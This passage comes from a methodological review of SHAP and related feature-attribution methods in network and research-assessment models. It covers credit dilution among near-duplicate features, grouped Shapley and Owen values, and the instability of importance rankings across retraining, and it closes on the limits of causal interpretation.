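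Degree was in a group of seven measures whose correlations with one another all exceeded 0.7. Closeness, which reflects a node's average distance from all the others, and eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours, were both in a group of four with correlations above 0.8. Betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a node, was one of five measures with weaker correlations with the rest. Adding betweenness to degree probably gives a study new information, but adding Katz centrality (a count of paths of all lengths, with less weight on long ones) may not.

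More than 38% of the pairs in this study had a correlation below 0.5, compared with only 3% in an earlier study that Bi and colleagues cite, *Consistency and differences between centrality measures across distinct classes of networks* (Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues, 2018). Bi and colleagues suggest that the newer measures they included explain the gap. Some of it comes from the choice of statistic, though, because Oldham and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau. For two normally distributed variables with a Pearson correlation of 0.7, Spearman's is 0.68 and tau is 0.49.

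Correlations between centrality measures also depend on the type of network. Oldham and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.91 between closeness and eigenvector centrality in a network of collaborating high-energy physicists, but −0.04 in a power grid. Few of the 80 networks in the 2025 study are co-authorship networks, so its averages are a rough guide at best, and researchers need to calculate the correlations in their own data.

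PageRank nearly duplicates degree in undirected networks. Zhang and Zhao report rank correlations above 0.89 between the two. They also retested a claim that multiplying neighbour scores by the two nodes' PageRanks improves predictions of new links. For six of the seven scores, the improvement was not consistent across their eight networks, partly because PageRank added little information beyond degree.

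### How copies dilute credit

If a model uses $k$ identical columns equally, the symmetry axiom gives each the same SHAP value, which is $1/k$ of their joint credit. Each column's bar in the importance chart is therefore $1/k$ as long as a single bar for the joint credit would be.

Suppose a model that predicts new collaborations includes six versions of a shared-co-author score. Their joint global importance is 0.30, split equally so that each has 0.05. Topic similarity has 0.08, and every other feature has less. The chart ranks topic similarity first, so a reader could easily conclude that common interests matter more than common acquaintances. The next table shows how the ranking changes with the number of versions when their joint importance stays at 0.30.

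| Versions of the shared-co-author score | Importance of each | Importance of topic similarity | First in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.08 | Shared co-authors |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Shared co-authors |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.08 | Topic similarity |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Topic similarity |

The feature ranking changes when researchers add a fourth version of the same measure, even if it is an exact copy and no prediction changes. A claim that attributes matter more than network structure can therefore result from the choice of columns.

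The same chart may also lead a reader to the opposite conclusion, that structure dominates, because six of the top ten features are structural. Near-duplicates shorten each bar but add more bars, so comparing the longest bars can understate the importance of structure, and counting bars can overstate it.

In a random forest, copies of a measure can also raise their joint importance. A forest with 18 features typically considers four at each split. If six of the 18 are versions of one score, at least one of them is available at 84% of splits, while topic similarity is available at only 22%. The trees will use the duplicated score more often simply because it is available more often.

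Real models seldom use near-copies equally. One version may take most of the credit, and retraining can pass that credit to another.

### Putting the credit back together

The simplest remedy is to sum the signed SHAP values of a feature group within each case, take the absolute value of each sum, and then average over cases. In the example with six scores, this gives shared co-authors a value of 0.30, well above topic similarity.

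Adding up the bars of an importance chart can overstate a group's importance, because positive and negative SHAP values don't cancel in the sum. The score $A-B$ from the last section, where A and B have the same value for 90% of pairs, shows how large the error can be. Marginal SHAP gives each feature a global importance of 0.5, so their bars add up to 1. But whenever A and B have the same value, their SHAP values are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. They sum to 1 or −1 only in the remaining 10% of pairs, so the group's true global importance is 0.1. Real studies can contain features like these. In Xu and colleagues' model, for example, the two measures of racial composition pushed predictions in opposite directions.

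A different remedy is to make each group a single player from the start. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, replace the features in the Shapley formula with $G$ groups, so that all the members of a group become known at once:

$$\phi_{g}=\sum_{T\subseteq \mathcal{G}\setminus\{g\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{g\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of all groups, and $T$ runs over the sets of groups that could come before group $g$. Combining 50 features into five groups also reduces the number of terms in the calculation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

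A group's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its members' SHAP values. Suppose the fever-and-cough tree from the first section instead predicts an 80% chance of collaboration for pairs with both many shared co-authors and similar topics, and 0 for everyone else. Everything else is as before, so each feature gets 30 points for a pair with both. If we record the shared co-authors in $k$ identical columns and compute conditional SHAP values, topic similarity adds 20 points when it comes before all the copies and 40 when it comes after at least one of them. It comes before all of them with probability $1/(k+1)$, so as $k$ grows, topic similarity gains credit and the copies' total falls below the 30 points they would get as a group.

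| | Each copy | All copies together | Topic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two columns | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Six columns | 3.8 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| Six columns as one group | – | 30 | 30 |

In this model, duplicating a measure reduces both each copy's share and the copies' total, which falls below the original 30 points. But the group's Shapley value stays at 30 for any number of copies.

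With marginal SHAP, the copies' total depends on how the trees use them. If each tree splits on only one copy, the total is still 30 points. If every tree requires two copies to be true before it predicts 80%, the total is 33.3 points, because the calculation includes impossible pairs in which one copy is true and the other false.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum and the group value agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are independent. The features in each group then share only what their own function contributes. For marginal SHAP, the groups need not be independent, since the average of each function depends only on its own group's features. A tree ensemble is generally such a sum only if no tree splits on features from two groups, which is unlikely once the trees are more than one split deep.

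Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, assign values to both features and groups. They average only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Each group's total then equals its group Shapley value, and the orders of arrival within the group determine how that total is divided among its members. In the example with six copies, each copy gets 5 points and topic similarity gets 30. The SHAP package can calculate Owen values with its general-purpose Partition explainer, but not with TreeSHAP.

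The difference between sums and groups also matters when one variable takes up several columns, such as a researcher's field coded as yes/no features. Amoukou and colleagues show that the columns' conditional SHAP values generally do not add up to the value of the original variable. In one simulated case, even the sign changed with the coding. They recommend treating the columns as one player and keeping the other features separate. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) extends the Shapley axioms to sets of features and defines a set's importance as its average contribution when all its features are added at once.

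### Testing groups of criteria for Brazilian grants

In *Auditing automated research assessment*, Gouveia, Silva and Amancio (2026) built feature groups into their analysis from the start, although they measured importance without SHAP. They studied the Research Productivity Grant of Brazil's National Council for Scientific and Technological Development. Grant holders start at Level 2 and can rise through four senior levels, from 1D to 1A. The official rules list many criteria, including publications, supervision and patents, and the researchers tested which ones distinguish the levels in practice.

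They studied computer scientists' grants from 2002 to 2023, counted each activity in the holders' online CVs, and added citation data from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Most activities had three columns each, covering the last five years, the five years before that, and everything earlier. Each set of three columns formed a starting block.

Gouveia and colleagues then merged related blocks. They defined the correlation between two blocks as the strongest rank correlation, ignoring sign, between any column of one and any column of the other. A program searched for the grouping with the highest total correlation within groups, requiring every pair of blocks in a group to correlate at 0.6 or more. For example, if block A correlates at 0.7 with both B and C, but B and C correlate at only 0.5, A can be grouped with B or C, but not both.

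The largest group contained 11 measures. Eight describe output and citations: total publications, yearly publications, journal publications, publications in foreign venues, highly cited publications, total citations, the h-index and the i10-index (the number of papers with at least ten citations). The other three are the average yearly numbers of distinct co-authors, foreign co-authors and partner institutions. The official rules put collaboration and bibliographic output in separate categories, but in these data the two were too closely related to separate at a threshold of 0.6.

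To test the groups, the researchers adapted Boruta, a method that looks for every feature with information about the outcome, including redundant ones. It works as follows:

1. Make a shuffled copy of each group by moving its values, all together, from one researcher to another. The copy has realistic values but no connection with the grant level.
2. Train a model on the real groups and the shuffled copies.
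3. Measure each group's permutation importance by shuffling all of its columns together.
4. Record a hit for each real group that is more important than the best shuffled copy.
5. Repeat the procedure, keep the groups that score hits significantly more than half the time, and drop those that do so significantly less. Test the undecided groups again, and reject any that are still undecided at the end.

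Shuffling whole groups is important because permutation importance fails differently from SHAP when measures are near-copies of each other. If only the h-index is shuffled, a model can get almost the same information from the i10-index and the citation count, so its performance barely falls. Each measure can then look useless even if the model depends heavily on all three together, whereas SHAP would give each a share of the credit.

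Gouveia and colleagues ran the test with four tree ensembles and two tasks. With all the features, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.966 when separating Level 1A from all other holders and 0.906 when separating Level 1 from Level 2. After the researchers kept only the selected groups for each task, the best AUCs were 0.968 and 0.908. (They write that the linear models improved on the second task, but the scores in their tables show the improvement on the first.)

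All four ensembles accepted three groups in both tasks: the 11 measures of output and collaboration, management positions, and a group made up of master's supervisions, master's and doctoral examination boards, and years since the doctorate. All four rejected 11 criteria in both tasks. Six of these were technologies, patents and software, each counted separately for Brazil and abroad. The other five were special courses, teaching materials, service on commission boards, peer review for funding agencies, and publications in high-impact venues. Some groups were accepted for only one task. For example, all four ensembles accepted funded projects, editorial boards and leadership measures for separating Level 1 from Level 2, but none accepted them for Level 1A.

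These rejections do not prove that the evaluators ignore the criteria. Permutation importance measures what a group adds to the others in the model, and high-impact publications may add little once the model includes the number of highly cited papers. The researchers note that patents may be missing from many CVs, and they could not use achievements that appear only in free text, such as founding a company. The data also contain only grant holders, and a standard that everyone must meet to receive a grant cannot distinguish one holder from another, however strictly the evaluators apply it. For the same reason, the results give little support to the suggestion that the selection of awardees "could be largely automated".

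The number of years since the doctorate predicted grant levels almost as well on its own as all the selected groups did together. Level 1A holders were mostly late in their careers, while the levels showed no clear pattern by h-index. The group of 11 measures includes a count of publications from more than ten years ago, which is zero for most people with short careers. The group could therefore predict grant level partly as a proxy for career age, even though career age belongs to another group.

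### Adding a network to a model of faculty hiring

Another way to test a group of features is to train models with and without it. In *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks*, Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad (2025) did this for 1,974 computer scientists who started their first US faculty job between 2010 and 2020. They predicted who would start at a top-ten department, as 22% did, and tested the models on those hired from 2018 onwards. The inputs were the rank of each person's PhD department, bibliometric features such as publication counts, and the co-authorship network.

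The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Adding the network raised it by 8.5% over PhD rank alone, 10.1% over bibliometric features alone, and 7.3% over both together. These are relative gains, and the last is an increase from 0.396 to about 0.425. The gain was largest for the top ten departments and shrank when the researchers widened the target to the top 20 or more.

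However, the main comparison did not test any type of model both with and without the network. Six types, including random forests and XGBoost, used only PhD rank and bibliometric features. Four kinds of graph neural network, which pass information along the network's links, always had the network. Dies and colleagues used a regression that allows for differences between model types, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the network's information from the advantages of graph models.

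The features also overlap. Seven of the 11 bibliometric measures already describe co-authors, for example the number of papers written with faculty from top-ten departments. Any information that these measures share with the network counts towards whichever enters the model first. The best scores in the article show how much the order matters:

| Inputs | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.222 |
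| Network only | 0.334 |
| PhD rank and bibliometric features | 0.424 |
| All three | 0.458 |

The network adds 0.034 to accuracy if it comes last and 0.112 if it comes first. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.073 for the network and 0.163 for PhD rank and bibliometric features together. These values divide the accuracy of retrained models rather than a single prediction, and each score comes from a different type of model, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the gain of 0.034 reflects only what the network adds beyond the other features, and should not serve as a measure of its total importance.

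### Replacing measures with latent factors

*Analysis of Relationships Between Paper Citations and Their Category Influencing Factors* (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced sets of measures with latent factors, which are variables that can't be observed directly. The author factor combined 16 measures, including publications, citations, the h-index and network centrality. The institution factor combined seven, and the paper factor ten, including novelty, number of references and the rank of the journal or conference.

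Sun and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 96,760 computer-science papers into four categories for each factor. They then fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables with a probability table for each variable. Among papers in the top author category, moving from the bottom to the top paper category raised the chance of being in the highest of four citation levels from 28.1% to 57%. Among papers in the top paper category, moving from the bottom to the top author category raised that chance from 25% to 57%. They conclude that author characteristics are the most critical factor.

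That conclusion depends on a difference of about 3 percentage points (32.0 against 28.9). The researchers also ordered each factor's categories by the average citations of their papers, so the outcome helped define "top" and "bottom". The categories for authors are very unevenly spaced. Papers in the top category averaged 4.13 times the normal number of citations for their field, and those in the other three averaged 2.00, 1.93 and 1.91 times.

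The author factor solves the dilution problem because SHAP no longer divides credit among its 16 measures. But it combines attribute and structural features, so it cannot show whether an author's record or network position matters more.

### What grouping costs

Every method of grouping involves a choice that can change the result. In the Brazilian study, high-impact publications were a separate criterion, which all four ensembles rejected. At a threshold below 0.6, the criterion might have joined the 11 measures of output and collaboration, which all four accepted, and so could have counted as part of an important group. At a threshold of 0.9, the 11 measures might have split into several groups that again competed for credit.

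Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for forming groups, and suggest comparing explanations based on several groupings. They distinguish grouping by meaning from grouping by statistical dependence. Network scores can also be grouped by their formulas, which requires no threshold. The scores built on $m$ belong together, and preferential attachment belongs with degree. If researchers choose the groups before they see any SHAP values, they are not tempted to pick the grouping that best supports their argument.

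The importance of a group of measures does not show which measure in it matters. A researcher cannot tell from the Brazilian results whether publishing more papers or working with more institutions is more closely related to a higher grant level. Owen values would divide the credit within the group, but when the measures are near-duplicates, that division again depends on which of them the trees happened to use.

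To distinguish between two near-duplicate measures, a study needs cases in which they disagree. For example, it could compare pairs of authors who have the same number of shared co-authors but very different Adamic-Adar scores. If pairs whose shared co-authors have few other collaborators later publish together more often, the Adamic-Adar index contains information that the count does not. If a dataset has only a handful of such pairs, no method of dividing credit between the measures can make up for the missing evidence.

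## Whether importance rankings survive retraining

When several features carry nearly the same information, their order in a SHAP chart can depend on the random seed, the number a training program uses to generate its random choices. The seed affects which cases each tree trains on, which features it may consider and often which cases end up in the test set. A ranking is stable if repeating the same method on the same data with a new seed gives the same ranking.

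Most stability tests use Spearman's correlation, which compares two whole rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. Some also compare the top five features in each ranking, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share four features score 0.67. For a single pair of features, the flip rate is the share of retrained models that put the two in the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%.

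A high correlation between rankings can hide changes at the top, which readers care about most. With 18 features, swapping first and second place still leaves a correlation of 0.998. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports a more extreme case from simulated data. The average correlation between its random-forest rankings was 0.978, but the average overlap between their top five features was only 0.375.

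### Equally accurate models, different explanations

In the earlier example, A (many shared co-authors) and B (a high Adamic-Adar score) agree for 90% of pairs. If both predict collaboration equally well, a model that uses only A is exactly as accurate as one that uses only B, and test accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But marginal and conditional SHAP both rank A first in the first model and B first in the second. Statisticians call this disagreement between equally accurate models the Rashomon effect.

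More data stabilize importance rankings only slowly when features are highly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses the standard result that, in a linear model with two features of correlation $\rho$, uncertainty about which feature has the larger coefficient grows with $1/(1-\rho)$. Compared with independent features, separating the two coefficients takes ten times as many cases at a correlation of 0.9 and a hundred times as many at 0.99.

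Different types of model can disagree more than retrained copies of one type. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether shipments would go by air, using 47 features. They retrained each of six models 20 times, each time with a new split between training and test data. The average overlap between the top five features from different runs was 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for the boosted trees. Between different types of model, it was 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

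The award study explained an XGBoost model in two fields and a support vector machine in the other two, so some of the differences between the fields' top indices may come from the type of model.

### First-mover bias in boosting

Boosted trees have another source of instability, because each tree depends on the ones before it. Caraker and colleagues call the result first-mover bias, meaning that a feature with an early lead tends to keep it. They illustrate it with a simplified form of boosting that fits one straight line at a time. Suppose features A and B have a correlation of 0.9, the outcome is A plus noise, and each step adds a tenth of the fitted line.

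1. The first step picks A and adds $0.1A$ to the model.
2. The error left to explain is $0.9A$ plus noise.
3. The gain from using A next is $0.9^2=0.81$. The gain from B is $0.9^2\times0.81\approx0.66$, because B is only an imperfect copy of A.
4. The second step therefore picks A again, and so does every later step.

In this example A's lead is justified, since the outcome depends on A alone. The simplified argument fails when the outcome depends equally on both features, as with $(A+B)/2$ plus noise. After a first step on A, the gain is 0.731 for A and 0.747 for B, so the next step uses B and the two features alternate. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that real boosted trees break the alternation because they split at thresholds, use several features per tree and are often limited to a random subset of the columns. The case for first-mover bias between equally useful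 features therefore depends on experiments.

The most direct experiment used groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As the researchers added trees to a single boosted model, the leading feature's share of its group's importance kept growing. When they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

They also measured how well whole rankings agreed across 50 repetitions, each with newly simulated data. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for 50 features in ten groups of five.

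| What SHAP explained | Correlation 0 within groups | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned XGBoost models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One XGBoost model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |

The very large model had the least stable rankings, and the gap between it and the other models widened as the features became more correlated, as expected from first-mover bias. But it was also less stable when the features were independent. It predicted worse than the others, so part of its instability probably comes from being a poor model.

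The differences can be much larger in real data. The Breast Cancer dataset, a standard test case, has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs are correlated above 0.9. The average correlation between rankings was 0.376 for the best single XGBoost model and 0.862 for an average over seeds. The 0.376 figure exaggerates the effect of the seed alone, because the best model's depth or learning rate could also change each time.

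### Why random forests spread the choice

In a random forest, no tree trains on the errors of another, so a feature gains no advantage from being chosen in an earlier tree. Each split also considers only a random subset of the features, which gives near-copies A and B many chances to be chosen without competing with each other. With 18 features and four candidates per split, B is a candidate at only 18% of the splits where A is one.

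If features A and B are equally likely to be the top split in each of 500 trees, one will typically lead the other by about 22 trees, for example 261 to 239, a ratio of 1.09. With 10,000 trees, the typical ratio falls to 1.02. On the Breast Cancer data, random-forest rankings had an average correlation of 0.922, far above the single boosted model's. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.990 between random-forest rankings from different seeds on elite football data, compared with 0.909 for a neural network.

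However, all the trees in a forest learn from the same dataset. If A happens to predict slightly better than B in that dataset, most trees will favour A, and adding trees only makes that accidental lead more consistent. A forest's ranking can therefore stay the same across any number of random seeds and still change with a new sample of researchers. In the freight study, where the training data changed from run to run, the forest's top five was slightly less stable than the boosted trees'.

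### An impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives three properties that a ranking of features might have:

- Faithful: if a model gives A a higher global importance than B, the ranking puts A above B.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features differently. Suppose feature A is more important than feature B in model 1 but less important in model 2. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say A above B. Because the ranking is stable, it also applies to model 2. But a ranking faithful to model 2 must put B above A, which is a contradiction. Putting B above A leads to the same contradiction with model 1.

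The premise does nearly all the work in this proof. One odd model in a million would be enough to satisfy it, so the theorem does not show how often rankings change in practice. Caraker and colleagues add that if two features are fully interchangeable, and the training algorithm treats them alike, either is equally likely to come out ahead. The flip rate is then 50%. For other pairs it is approximately

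$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features' importances over many models, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A highly correlated pair is therefore unstable only if the two features also have similar importance. In the Breast Cancer data, the largest perimeters and areas of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Two other measurements have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one is clearly more important. In data from the loan site LendingClub, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable. The paper's abstract is too strong when it describes ranking any collinear pair as a coin flip.

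The researchers checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The formalization has 305 theorems and 16 axioms, but some results assume more than others.

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | A Lean proof that assumes only that two models disagree |
| In boosting, the first mover gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of its near-copy | A Lean proof from axioms about how often trees split on each feature, and about importance being proportional to splits |
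| In random forests, the lead shrinks with the square root of the number of trees | An informal argument, although the paper's discussion lists it as proved |

The Lean proof confirms that the boosting formula follows from its axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. The formula correctly predicts that the first mover will have more splits than the others in its group, but it greatly overstates the lead. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts 5.3 times as many splits, while the measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6.

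### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how often retraining changes the importance ranking of correlated features. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, changing only the seed, and compared the global importances of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature was more important. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

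These figures show that unstable pairs are common, but most published headline findings might still hold, because a dataset counts as unstable even if its only unstable pair is the features ranked 40th and 41st.

The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many pairs whose true flip rate is just above 10%. But sampling error can also inflate the figure, because a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck. If the pairs were independent, a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of being labelled unstable. This may partly explain why larger datasets look so much worse.

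The version of TreeSHAP could also matter. The paper's sample code supplies no background data, so it computes path-dependent values, which vary with the order of splits. If the survey used the same settings, some of the flips may come from the algorithm rather than from differences in the models' predictions.

Rankings can also be very stable when features are strongly correlated. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used XGBoost to predict whether students would answer questions correctly. Their 13 features included a pair with a correlation of 0.92. The rankings had rank correlations of 0.989 or more across seeds, subsets of the data and both versions of TreeSHAP. With 13 features, 0.989 corresponds to two swaps between neighbours in the ranking. Their datasets had about 2.6 million and 241,000 student responses, far more data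 than researchers can collect for most studies of awards or breakthroughs.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Since the theorem rules out having all three properties, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages SHAP values over many independently trained models and reports a tie when the average does not separate two features. The full version trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, and selects up to 30 that rely on different features.

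Retraining one model with new seeds worked as well as DASH in the simulations with linear effects. DASH did better on the Breast Cancer data (0.925 against 0.862) and in simulations with strong correlations and nonlinear effects. Averaging over seeds is a reasonable start for most studies, since it only requires adding a loop to existing code.

If all the models use the same background data, then by the additivity axiom their average SHAP values are exactly the SHAP values of a model that averages their outputs. In that case, the objection that an average explanation describes no actual model doesn't hold. A study could report the combined model's accuracy alongside its explanation.

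This works only if researchers average the signed values for each case before taking absolute values, as Caraker and colleagues do in the first-mover paper. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, they average the global importances instead. Suppose the Jaccard coefficient raises a pair's prediction by 0.05 in half of the models and lowers it by 0.05 in the other half. The signed values average to 0, but the absolute values average to 0.05, just as they would if all the models agreed.

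Averaging alone does not settle the order of two interchangeable features. The gap between them shrinks, but it remains equally likely to favour either one. A study therefore needs a rule for when to report a tie. With $M$ models, Caraker and colleagues compute

$$Z=\frac{|\text{mean gap}|}{\text{standard deviation of the gap}/\sqrt{M}}$$

and treat the pair as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96. For example, suppose that over 25 models the number of common neighbours has an average importance of 0.060 and the Adamic-Adar index has 0.055, and that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then $Z=0.005/(0.02/5)=1.25$, and the study should report a tie. To get the order of the averages right 95% of the time, it would need about $2.71\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ models, which is 44 here.

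The paper's summary recommends averaging at least 25 models, but some pairs of features need many more. For perimeter and area in the Breast Cancer data, the formula gives about 120. The flip rate was still 30% when the researchers averaged 25 models. They report that it fell to zero with 50, but they had only 50 models, so only one average was possible and the ranking could not flip.

If a pair passes the test, the order of its averages is probably right, but at $Z=1.96$ with 25 models, about 35% of individual models still rank the pair the other way round. The paper gives 2.5%, which does not follow from its own formula. With only five models, the cut-off should be 2.78 instead of 1.96, because five values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

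The paper also offers a quick check that needs only one model and compares how often its trees split on each feature. On the Breast Cancer data, 94% of the feature pairs flagged by the check were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. When it flags no pairs, that is weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

The sample code changes only the seed, but XGBoost's default settings use every row and column for every tree, so all 25 models are identical. The gaps then have no variation, and the test cannot flag any pair. Researchers need to turn on row or column sampling, or resample the data, before they retrain.

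### Stable rankings of confounded associations

Retraining many times removes the effect of random choices in training but adds no information about the world. In one simulation by Caraker and colleagues, only one of two features affected the outcome, and the other was a passive copy of it, with a correlation of 0.9. Every method ranked the true cause first in all 50 repetitions, but the passive copy still received 6.8% of the credit from the best single model and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, its share under DASH rose to 17.3%.

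That simulation at least included the true cause among the inputs. Without it, the passive copy would have received all the credit in every model, whatever the seed. Models that predict citations also omit paper quality, the likely confounder in Ha's ranking, so the journal could rank first in every retraining even if it had little effect of its own.

### Studies that explain one model or a few networks

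There is some evidence that SHAP handles correlated features better than permutation importance, but its rankings can still be too unstable to call robust. In the Breast Cancer data, 41% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% under TreeSHAP, compared with 91% under permutation importance. Some studies nonetheless treat SHAP as a solution to correlated features. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022), which uses SHAP to find what distinguishes core researchers from peripheral ones, credits it with better "robustness to correlated variables" than other methods.

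In the co-authorship study, Mosallaie and colleagues list six versions of a shared-co-author score among the key predictors of new links. If the six were fully interchangeable, two independently trained models would agree on which one ranked first a sixth of the time, and on the full order once in 720. The real scores are not fully interchangeable, so agreement should be higher, but a single chart cannot show how much higher.

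Retraining would also help explain why the shared-co-author features had no consistent direction in networks 3 and 8. The input years of these networks do not overlap (2002–2005 and 2007–2010), so the cause could be a real change over time or unstable SHAP values.

To tell these apart, the researchers could train perhaps 50 models on each network and record whether a high Jaccard coefficient raises or lowers the prediction in each model. They should also repeat the random discarding of cases used to balance the classes, which is also arbitrary and can affect the result. If the direction varies among models of the same network, the credit is unstable and the difference between the networks needs no historical explanation. The summed SHAP values of all six scores might still have a consistent direction, which the study could report instead.

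If nearly all the models of network 3 give one result and nearly all those of network 8 give the opposite, random variation in training probably doesn't explain the difference. The difference could still come from the particular authors in each network, and the researchers could check this by leaving out random groups of authors and retraining. They could also compare all 12 networks, because a lasting change in how researchers collaborate should appear as a gradual shift across them. However, neighbouring networks will look alike partly because they share most of their input years.

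## What an attribution would need to count as a cause

Even a ranking that never changes between retrained models describes predictions, while most readers of these studies want to know about causes. Suppose two researchers have three co-authors in common, and a model gives them a 30% chance of publishing together when the average pair gets 6%. Three questions about them sound alike:

- How much of the 24-point gap comes from the shared co-authors?
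- What would the model predict if that input changed from three to four?
- How much more likely would a joint paper become if the two researchers really gained a fourth shared co-author?

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the gap between a model's prediction and a baseline prediction, for a given value function. Anyone with the trained model can compute its prediction for a changed input, but the effect of actually adding a fourth co-author to a paper is causal and cannot be calculated from the model alone. SHAP's *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* warns that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal".

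### From a SHAP value to a changed input

Raising a feature can lower the model's prediction even when the feature's SHAP value is positive. Suppose a model uses only a pair's combined career age. It predicts a 10% chance of collaboration for the half of pairs with less than 10 years, 50% for the quarter with 10 to 20 years, and 30% for the quarter with more than 20. The average prediction is 25%, so career age has a SHAP value of +25 percentage points for a pair with 18 years. But raising that pair's career age to 21 would lower the prediction by 20 points.

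Suppose instead that the model predicts 80% for the youngest pairs. The average rises to 60%, and the SHAP value of the pair with 18 years falls to −10 points. Going from 18 to 21 years still lowers the prediction by 20 points. The SHAP value compares the pair with the average, so it depends on what the model predicts for very different pairs.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, but conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated, since it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

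The proof shows that any behaviour of a model near a case is compatible with any attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell a model whose output rises with the feature from one whose output falls. In the worst case, no test based on attributions alone can beat guessing. The theorem assumes a class of models that can represent many continuous, piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks can. Tree ensembles are step functions, so the theorem does not cover them, but the career-age example shows that changing a distant leaf can similarly change the attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

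Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets. In one test, they used the sign and size of each attribution to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. However, SHAP would fail this test even on a simple linear model, because a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative SHAP value in every case where the feature is below its average. The sign alone is therefore right only about half the time. A reader of a beeswarm plot could do better, because the plot also shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

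Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. This is easy with trees, because the prediction can change only at a split threshold. If a model splits on career age at 200 values, 201 predictions give the complete curve for one pair. For overlapping network scores, researchers can add a link to the network, recompute every feature and run the model again. The result is the model's response to a change that could really happen, but it is still only a prediction.

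### A causal graph for co-authorship

To reason about the real effect, researchers need a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means the first directly affects the second. Klebel and Traag recommend such graphs in *Introduction to causality in science studies* because the graphs make causal assumptions visible. They write that many publications in the field lack suitable methods for their causal claims, and that mistaking predictive effects for causal ones can harm policy.

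The table describes one plausible graph for a first joint paper by two researchers. The shared laboratory is missing from most bibliometric data.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Seniority → publications | Papers accumulate over a career |
| Publications → shared co-authors | Each paper can add co-authors |
| Publications → joint paper | Productive authors start more projects, but may have less time for new partners |
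| Topic similarity → shared co-authors | People in one specialty work with the same colleagues |
| Topic similarity → joint paper | Related expertise makes joint work easier |
| Shared co-authors → joint paper | A mutual colleague can introduce the two |
| Shared laboratory → topic similarity, shared co-authors, joint paper | Laboratory members study related subjects, work with the same people and work with one another |

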